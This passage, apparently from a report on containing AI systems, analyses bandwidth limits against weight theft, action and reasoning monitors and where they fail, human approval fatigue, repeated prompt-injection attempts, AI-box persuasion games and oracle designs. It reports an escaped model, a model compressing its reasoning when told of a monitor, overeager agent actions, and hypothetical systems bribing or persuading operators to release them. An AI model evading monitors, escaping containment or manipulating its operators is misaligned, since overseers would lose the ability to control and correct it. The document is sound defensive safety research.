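This takes disk space and time, and it prevents agents from working together on the same files. A compromise is to allow only a narrow link between agents. For example, one agent might read untrusted web pages and pass a few structured facts, such as a price and a date, to a main agent that never sees the raw text. Anthropic considers this useful but warns that the main agent may trust the reply too much because it comes from a fellow agent.

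Very strict separation can also weaken containment. Proctor and Neumann considered a system with entirely separate hardware for each level of secrecy. The machines could leak nothing to one another, but people would have to retype data or carry it between them, and the complicated procedures would make accidental leaks more frequent. Babcock and colleagues similarly argue that developers of disconnected machines may create unintended connections to get around technical problems.

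### What a bandwidth limit can stop

If operators can't close a channel, they can limit its bandwidth, the number of bits it carries per second. How much this helps depends on the size of what they want to protect. One terabyte of model weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1 Mbit/s, or 10⁶ bits per second, copying all of it out takes 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days. At 10 kbit/s, it takes 8 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 25 years. A 200-character message, at eight bits per character, is only 1,600 bits and takes 0.16 seconds at the slower rate.

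| Rate | 1 terabyte of weights | 200-character message | 256-bit encryption key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 0.0016 seconds | 0.0003 seconds |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 0.16 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 bit/s | 250,000 years | 27 minutes | 4 minutes |

A bandwidth limit can stop a model's weights from leaving the sandbox, but it can't stop a harmful sentence or a stolen key. Delaying a message that short by even a day would require a limit of about 0.02 bits per second, which is too slow for any system to return useful work.

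The limit must also leave room for legitimate output. A small research team might manage with 10 kbit/s, but a commercial model sends text to many people at once. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses whether such a service could limit the total data that ever leaves its servers. It argues that a company expecting to run its best model on vastly more text than it used in training would spend its money better by training a stronger model. Under a common rule for training efficiently, a model has about one parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) for every twenty tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. Over its lifetime, the model might then generate about as many tokens as it has parameters.

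A model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. If it generates 500 billion tokens and each takes about ten bits to send, all its text comes to 5 × 10¹² bits, which is less than the size of the weights. If total outgoing data is capped at that amount, even an attacker who controlled every outgoing bit couldn't remove a complete copy. But if the model generates a hundred times as much text, its output is about sixty times the size of the weights, and a cap high enough to let all that text out would no longer prevent the theft of a complete copy.

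Redwood proposes that the company compress the output. The company would train a weaker model, whose loss it could accept, to imitate the stronger one, and run it both inside and outside the protected servers. Because the weaker model can predict most of the text, the servers need to send only enough information to correct its predictions. Redwood thinks a hundredfold reduction is plausible, which would bring the second example back to 5 × 10¹² bits.

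Redwood Research estimates about a 25% chance that the scheme would guarantee, relatively cheaply, that attackers can't take the weights without physically entering the data centre. It puts the chance that limits and compression would be useful even without a guarantee at about 60%. These estimates come from a post written before GPT-5 by a self-described non-expert in security. Today's agents may write far more text per parameter than the post assumed, although, as the post notes, reasoning that nobody needs to read can stay inside. Upload limits also don't stop an attacker who has taken over the servers from using the model there.

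Even when total output is larger than the weights, an attacker can probably hide weight data in only a small part of it, because users would notice if their answers became strange. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates how likely the model is to have produced each token without tampering, then calculates an upper bound on how much information someone could have hidden in ordinary traffic. The method is meant for an attacker who has tampered with the software that runs the model. As the paper acknowledges, it does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, which is a serious gap if the model itself is untrusted.

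### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic announced bandwidth limits in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards that it first applied to Claude Opus 4. The limits restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). If an unusual amount of data starts to leave, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It aimed to make the permitted rates so low that a thief who had already broken into its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed. It also expected that it might eventually have to keep weights on disconnected networks.

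An early benefit was that Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, because it could not set a low limit without knowing how much of the existing traffic was necessary. Knowing this also improved its ability to detect attacks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the limits as network-level restrictions. It says they make moving "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than preventing theft. Neither description of the limits gives rates, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Anthropic's models.

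Other controls on the weights resemble the short-lived credentials that Cowork uses. In 2025, an employee who needed access had to present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expired after a limited time. According to the February report, privileged accounts must also log in again every hour. The systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Anthropic also restricts where in cloud storage anyone can write the weights.

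Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It says they do not cover state attackers with novel methods, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. An untrusted model working on those systems would arguably be closer to such an insider than to an outside thief. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* adds that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. A limit on traffic leaving Anthropic's own environment would do little to stop someone at a cloud company who could copy the weights directly.

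## Monitoring what the system says and does

A bandwidth limit applies equally to all data, so it can't block a harmful sentence without also blocking useful ones. To tell them apart, operators need a monitor, which can be a person, a program or a model, and can inspect the system's outputs, actions and internal states. A monitor lets operators leave a channel open for most purposes, but the boundary then fails whenever the monitor misses something harmful.

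### Rules and classifiers

The simplest monitor applies a fixed rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. It checks each step just before the program carries it out, and stops the program if the step would break the rule.

Schneider proved that a monitor limited to watching a program's steps and halting it can enforce only policies that a program breaks at some definite step, such as "never delete this folder." It cannot enforce "never reveal what is in this file," because whether a message reveals the contents depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor observes only what the program actually did. Operators can enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on sending anything after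 a read, but this also blocks harmless messages.

Rules also fail when people write them too loosely. Claude Code lets users list commands that may run without approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of its active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in effect allows almost any action.

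An output classifier is a model that sorts each answer or command into categories, such as harmful and harmless, before it leaves the sandbox. It can recognise dangerous content in wordings nobody thought to list, but it misses harm that depends on something outside the text. For example, uploading code may be routine if the destination is a team's private repository (a shared store of code) but a leak if the repository is public. Anthropic therefore made its monitor check whether the destination is public before it decides.

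### Models that read actions

A monitor can also read the history of a session and judge each new action against it. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a monitor to replace most permission prompts, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The agent may read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check, because reading changes nothing and developers can review the edits later. A second model checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run.

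This second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the monitor into a bad decision, and the tool results because they might contain hostile instructions. Including both also made the monitor perform worse in tests. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the monitor missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

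Without this information, the monitor can misjudge what the agent is doing. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the name in a database or invented it. Consent is a bigger problem. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not be giving it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

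BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a small test of this weakness, in which permitted and forbidden targets were close together. Auto mode let through 81% of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked about 20% of the 111 legitimate ones. Some of the misses occurred because the actions never reached the second model, but the miss rate was still 70% among the kinds of action that model checks. The test was deliberately hard, but it shows how much a monitor's measured accuracy depends on the test cases.

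### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many recent models write out their reasoning as text (a chain of thought) before they act. A monitor that reads this text can detect a harmful plan before any action reveals it. Anthropic considers such a monitor complementary to one that reads actions. It may find harmful intent in the reasoning of a model whose actions all look innocent, and the action monitor may still block a harmful action when the model leaves its intent out of its reasoning.

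Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if people can read the reasoning and it reflects what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported a decline in the "monitorability" of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning roughly how well a monitor can judge the model from its written reasoning. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes the reasoning as shorter and more compressed, which leaves a monitor less to read.

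Astra also seems to adjust its reasoning to its circumstances. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding in one evaluation that merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. This is bad for monitoring, because written reasoning is good evidence only if the model doesn't shape it for a reader.

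None of this shows that Astra is more inclined to misbehave, and OpenAI's tests found it less likely to try to evade its cybersecurity restrictions, according to Gizmodo. But independent evidence of what the model intends has declined just as the model has become more capable. According to Futurum Group, OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline without new ways to verify the model's alignment.

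Another kind of monitor examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, instead of readable text. Developers can train a small classifier, or probe, to recognise suspicious patterns in these activations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system in which such classifiers inspect every token the model generates. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. A probe produces a score but no explanation, and it may miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training examples. It also needs access to the model's internals, so customers who use a model over the internet usually can't add their own probes.

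OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a company running models on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more to monitor all of those models.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that runs 20 commands a minute could run 600 in half an hour, so a monitor that works this way can limit damage but often can't prevent it.

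Monitors also miss anything that happens where they are not running. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal use of its strongest models and on their main training runs, and did not cover all work with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped in July. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. For other models at least as capable as Sol, it requires monitoring in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools.

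### Human approval

A person who approves an agent's actions usually sees a command or a short description and decides whether to allow it before it runs. People approve almost everything, even though they know better than any program what they wanted and so should be good at spotting an action that goes too far. In figures Anthropic gave in May 2026, users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and in its August figures they approved 97%. These rates don't show how many dangerous requests people let through, and it took an experiment to measure that.

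Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have caught only six more.

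The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue, and it limits how much operators can gain by asking people for approval more often. Auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands throughout a session.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers who were. Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when agents work without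 interruption, though it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may oversee agents better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of permission requests. Many of these rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a perceived danger, but they suggest that users read the plans. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting only helps if users notice that something has gone wrong, which becomes harder as agents write longer commands and work in groups. Sandboxing can reduce the number of permission prompts.

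### False alarms and misses

Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions (90% recall) and flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 90 harmful actions and miss 10. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions.

The monitor raises 111 false alarms for every real one. It is still useful, because a flagged action is about ninety times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But a person who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours, or about four working weeks, and, going by the experiment with the testers, would soon stop looking closely. For half the alarms to be real, with the same recall, the monitor could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

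Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag actions that score above a threshold chosen by operators. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also raises more false alarms. Some harmless actions score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold catches every harmful action without raising false alarms.

Auto mode shows the size of this trade-off. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. A second stage reasons more carefully about the actions the first flags, and clears most of them. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own staff, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The table applies these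 rates to the same imaginary million actions.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93 | about 85,000 | about 910 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83 | about 4,000 | about 48 |

Adding the second stage lets about ten more harmful actions through but removes about 81,000 false alarms. Operators would do better with the first stage alone only if one harmful action were worse for them than nearly 8,000 false alarms. That probably isn't the case for most coding work, but it might be for an action that could destroy a company's main database.

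How much a false alarm disrupts a task also depends on how the system responds. When auto mode refuses an action, it notifies Claude, which usually finds another way. If every false alarm ended the session instead, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would give a task with 1,000 checked actions about a 98% chance of ending early.

Anthropic reported in May that about 83% of overeager actions were caught, which is the same result as the 17% miss rate. With only 52 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

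Better information can improve a monitor in a way that moving its threshold can't. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a repository was public, and its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated monitor caught about half of the ones the old monitor had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old monitor had caught. Anthropic doesn't say how the change affected false alarms, so some of the gain may have come from the monitor being stricter rather than better informed.

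### Repeated attempts

An error rate for one attempt can be misleading if an attacker can try many times. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that about 0.1% of single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 with hostile instructions succeeded on a benchmark from the AI security testing company Gray Swan. When the attacker could make 100 attempts and learn from earlier failures, the success rate was 5–6%.

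If each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured rate is lower, even though an attacker who learns should do better than one who doesn't. Rounding may explain the difference, since Anthropic gives only a rounded figure for single attempts. If the true rate were 0.06%, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 5.8% of the time.

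Attacks may also differ in difficulty. Suppose that each attempt has a 1.25% chance of success in 8% of the test scenarios and no chance in the other 92%. The average success rate for a single attempt is again 0.1%, and the average chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 5.7%. The comparison therefore can't show whether adapting helped the attackers, or by how much.

Operators also can't use it to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. In the example with uneven scenarios, the rate could never exceed 8%, but if each attempt had an independent 0.06% chance of success, it would reach about 45%. The figures do show that a series of 100 attempts succeeded some fifty or sixty times as often as a single attempt, so the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to the danger from a persistent attacker.

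Anthropic commissioned a newer test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three newer Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so the monitor had little to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the new ones. Monitoring had a clearer effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where an automated review reduced the attack success rate from about 19% to 6%.

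Operators can limit the number of attempts. Auto mode hands control to a person after the monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and stops the program if nobody is available. A weak monitor can still let an attempt through within these limits. If it missed 17% of attempts at random, at least one of three would get through about 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a monitor that has blocked an action once will often block it again.

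### Whether a program can decide what is harmful

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues mathematically that no monitor can be perfect. It proves that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

The proof builds on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program T and input I, whether T eventually stops or runs forever. Now suppose that somebody had a perfect harm checker, Harm(R, D), which always stated correctly whether program R would harm people when run on input D. The proof then goes as follows:

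1. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot harm anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise does not.
4. The harm checker's answer about HaltHarm therefore also reveals whether T stops.
5. The checker would thus solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

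To apply this to a superintelligent system, the paper assumes that the system can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Deciding whether such a system is safe would then require an answer for every possible program.

The proof is sound, but the paper defines containment more strictly than necessary, as stopping a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. A boundary could instead use a checker that answers "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know", and allow only the programs that the checker has shown to be harmless. Such a boundary need never let a harmful program through, and the theorem implies only that it must sometimes refuse a harmless one. Its usefulness depends on how many harmless programs the checker can recognise.

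A boundary can also check a program as it runs, rather than predict everything beforehand. A monitor like Schneider's could let HaltHarm run T for as long as T takes, and stop the program when it reached the harmful step, without first determining whether T stops. But the monitor would have to detect the harmful step. That is easy in the proof, where the harm is a single labelled operation, and much harder when the harm comes from a plausible piece of advice.

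The theorem also covers all possible programs, while engineers can choose which ones to build. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, seL4's developers could prove properties of one particular kernel. CSER adds that engineers could in principle build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

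Alfonseca and colleagues thought such restrictions useless for superintelligence. They argue that a system that helps with epidemics or poverty needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input, which existing verification methods can't handle. CSER replies that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, yet people's choices still follow some logic. It accepts that the consequences of a complex system may be very hard to predict in practice.

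*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives neural networks with a fixed number of layers as an example of a restricted class. Such a network always finishes after a fixed amount of computation. If its input has L bits, a checker could try all 2^L inputs and judge every output, so the question has a computable answer. But even a 300-bit input has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, far too many to try.

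They therefore propose judging each output as the network produces it and replacing any that fails with a safe default. This filter is a boundary that blocks whatever it doesn't approve, and it works for any system that always finishes. The difficulty is then in writing a program that recognises harmful outputs, since whether an answer is harmful may depend on what people later do with it.

Operators can avoid the general case, even with an agent that writes its own programs, by setting a time limit after which everything in the sandbox stops. Turing's proof also concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. But Melo and colleagues point out that finite memory helps little, because a complete check of one computer would need a much larger one.

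*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, and that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that an approximate checker might, at best, have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. Yampolskiy is right that even a very small rate could be too high for a system that takes billions of actions, any one of which might be catastrophic. But today's monitors are far from that limit, and they miss harmful actions for reasons unrelated to the halting problem: they misjudge consent, reviewers get tired, or nobody has switched them on.

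## Influence on the people and institutions that use the answers

Even a perfectly sandboxed AI system can influence the outside world through its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how a capable system might escape by feigning benevolence, offering bribes, making threats, or giving answers whose side effects eventually lead people to release it.

A monitor might notice a bribe or a threat, but harmful advice can look just like good advice. Suppose a hospital asks the system which of two scheduling programs to buy. The system could recommend the one that would give AI systems more access to patient records, and do so using only true statements.

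### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Yudkowsky role-played a boxed AI in two games, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. He offered Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box. After the second game, he wrote down a protocol. The AI player could not offer the gatekeeper anything of value in real life. The gatekeeper had to release the AI deliberately, so tricking the gatekeeper into it did not count. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking until the time was up. Neither player could reveal anything except the outcome unless both agreed.

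Yudkowsky's page does not name the winners. *AI-Box Experiment*, a page on a personal website, credits him with winning both games and three of five overall. *AI-box experiment*, an online article, quotes his account of the three later games, which had stakes of up to $5,000. He won one, lost two and then stopped. Justin Corwin played 26 games without a time limit and, according to Bloom and Multicore, won many but not all of them. A later player, Tuxedage, accepted two more challenges for money to find out whether an earlier victory had been luck, and lost both.

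If the reports are honest, these games show that even a determined gatekeeper can give in, but they show very little about how often persuasion works. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were also not a random sample, since Yudkowsky's opponents approached him and Corwin sought out his own. Without transcripts of Yudkowsky's games, nobody else can tell whether his winning arguments would work on a trained operator or only suited a particular opponent.

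The protocol also differs from real containment in ways that favour each side. The gatekeeper had to decide without consulting a real colleague and accept the AI player's word for the result of any test. Real operators could avoid both disadvantages. But the AI player got no credit for persuading the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint or allow a limited internet connection, either of which might be all a real system needs.

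### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It reports four experiments, with methods registered in advance, that compared AI with human persuaders. The researchers, mostly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

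In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows each human group's effect relative to this control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

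| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, and they could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. (The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, where the AI did slightly better than its average.)

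The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Operators could impose the same limit on a contained system, but it may not help much, since the AI kept about 70% of its persuasive effect under it.

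Participants also did little to filter out false claims. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on them better than the number of accurate claims did. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7 pence.

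When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about lasting changes of opinion, but it matters less for containment, because an operator persuaded to open a network connection may do the damage the same day. A waiting period before any such change takes effect might help, though the study did not measure how much persuasion wears off within days.

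These figures don't measure how likely an operator is to release a system. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to refuse, and they discussed public policy or a very small gift. Trained staff who expect manipulation may do better. But staff may talk to the same system every day for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

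### Restricting what the system may answer

If operators can't rely on readers to resist an AI system's influence, they can restrict what those readers see. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, discusses ways to control an oracle, which is an AI system that may only answer questions.

Bostrom later suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agree. This can catch an oracle that lies for reasons the others don't share. It works best for questions with short answers, because two honest oracles will rarely write the same page of advice, and a person or another system must then judge whether the pages agree. It fails if the oracles share a flaw, which is likely if they learned from similar data. Oracles with the same hidden aim might also choose the same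 false answer without communicating.

Armstrong and O'Rourke studied a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers its operators consider safe. They assume that the system gets its highest possible reward for escaping and that some message would persuade people to release it. The system can't send that message if it isn't on the list. Operators might make the list by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. Nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably, and as with the bandwidth limits on model weights, a short message may be enough to do harm.

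For example, the list might name companies, and the question might be which one's shares will rise most next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward (n − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the chosen one. With five companies, the oracle would get 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

An oracle asked to predict which of five stocks will perform best can make almost any of them the winner if investors buy the one it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle has answered. Questions about astronomy would usually meet this condition, but questions about share prices often would not.

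Several short answers can also combine into a long one. Suppose operators believe that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is fine if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. But if they can only check the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The same could happen with one oracle over several questions, unless it cares only about the reward for its next answer.

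### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, can give answers of any length. Its reward gives it no reason to manipulate the reader, because it gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

Each time the oracle answers, a random process decides whether to hide the answer. In most cases it doesn't. The oracle then gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Occasionally the process hides the answer from everyone for good, which is called an erasure. An automatic system waits to find out what really happens, compares this with the hidden answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In symbols, the reward is

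R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation of F.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors and customers reacted to its forecasts. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would earn 6 with nobody reading the forecast, but people read a forecast of 6, it earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong.

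An ordinary oracle is rewarded for the accuracy of answers that people read, so it would learn to predict 10.5. That forecast would lead the company to earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, which would make the forecast correct. To compare the two kinds of oracle, let the score be 100 minus the square of the error.

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Ordinary oracle's reward | Profit in an erasure | Counterfactual oracle's reward in an erasure |
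|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 96.8 | 6 | 100 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 100 | 6 | 79.8 |

If erasures, in which nobody reads the forecast, happen 1% of the time, the counterfactual oracle's average reward is 1.00 for the honest forecast and about 0.80 for the self-fulfilling one. A message that persuaded its readers to open the sandbox would earn no more, because the reward is 0 whenever people read the message, whatever they do. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero in erasures but not when people read the forecasts, as the design implies.

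The drawback is that a counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. This is often what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good prediction of a risk should prevent itself from coming true, and the oracle can predict a flood that its readers then avert. But it can't directly forecast how a company will perform once the forecast is public.

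Some answers also have to actually be erased. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the answer is hidden, somebody must still test the treatment, or the automatic system has nothing to compare the answer with. The oracle learns only from these cases, so at an erasure rate of 1%, it would take 50,000 questions to produce 500 cases to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses to plan its answers. Its operators don't have to discard any real answers, but the design then depends on the system planning with that model.

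The operators must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will, it will forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and the two could again influence each other's results. An institution that depends on forecasts would find this rule hard to follow, because an erasure leaves it without a forecast.

The argument assumes that the oracle tries to maximise this reward within a single question and can't tamper with the automatic scorer. An untrusted system may pursue other goals instead, for example because its training data was poisoned, in which case this reward wouldn't influence its behaviour. Today's chat models are also a poor fit, since developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards them for saying what readers like. The counterfactual oracle is a convincing solution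 to the incentive problem, but applying it takes more than changing the rules for reading an existing model's output.

### Institutions that depend on the answers

An institution can become dependent on an AI system even if the system manipulates no one. Suppose a city uses one to forecast housing demand and, after two good years, stops employing its human forecasters. The system's forecasts may be as good as before, but the city can no longer check them independently. If the operators then discovered a serious flaw in the system, they would have to either keep using its bad forecasts or go without any.

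Competition makes this harder to avoid. A company that gives its AI agents access to customers, suppliers and payments can work faster than one whose agents wait for a person, and it benefits immediately while others bear part of the risk. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect similar pressure among private users. They cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals, and suggest that people may want their assistants to negotiate ever faster. An individual who refused might get worse prices.

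Dependence on an AI system also gives power to its supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a developer could influence political contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. A sandbox around the model does not prevent this, because the developer is outside it.

### Agent economies and their boundary with the human one

When many agents trade with one another, containment has to cover more than a single system. Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. They ask whether people designed such an economy or it arose by accident, and how permeable its boundary with the human economy is. They think the present course leads to a large, accidental and highly permeable agent economy.

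The paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010 as a warning. Automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene, which contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. A crash like this causes real losses if the market is permeable, whereas in a sealed market it would only be an experiment. The paper accepts that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, so it proposes soft boundaries.

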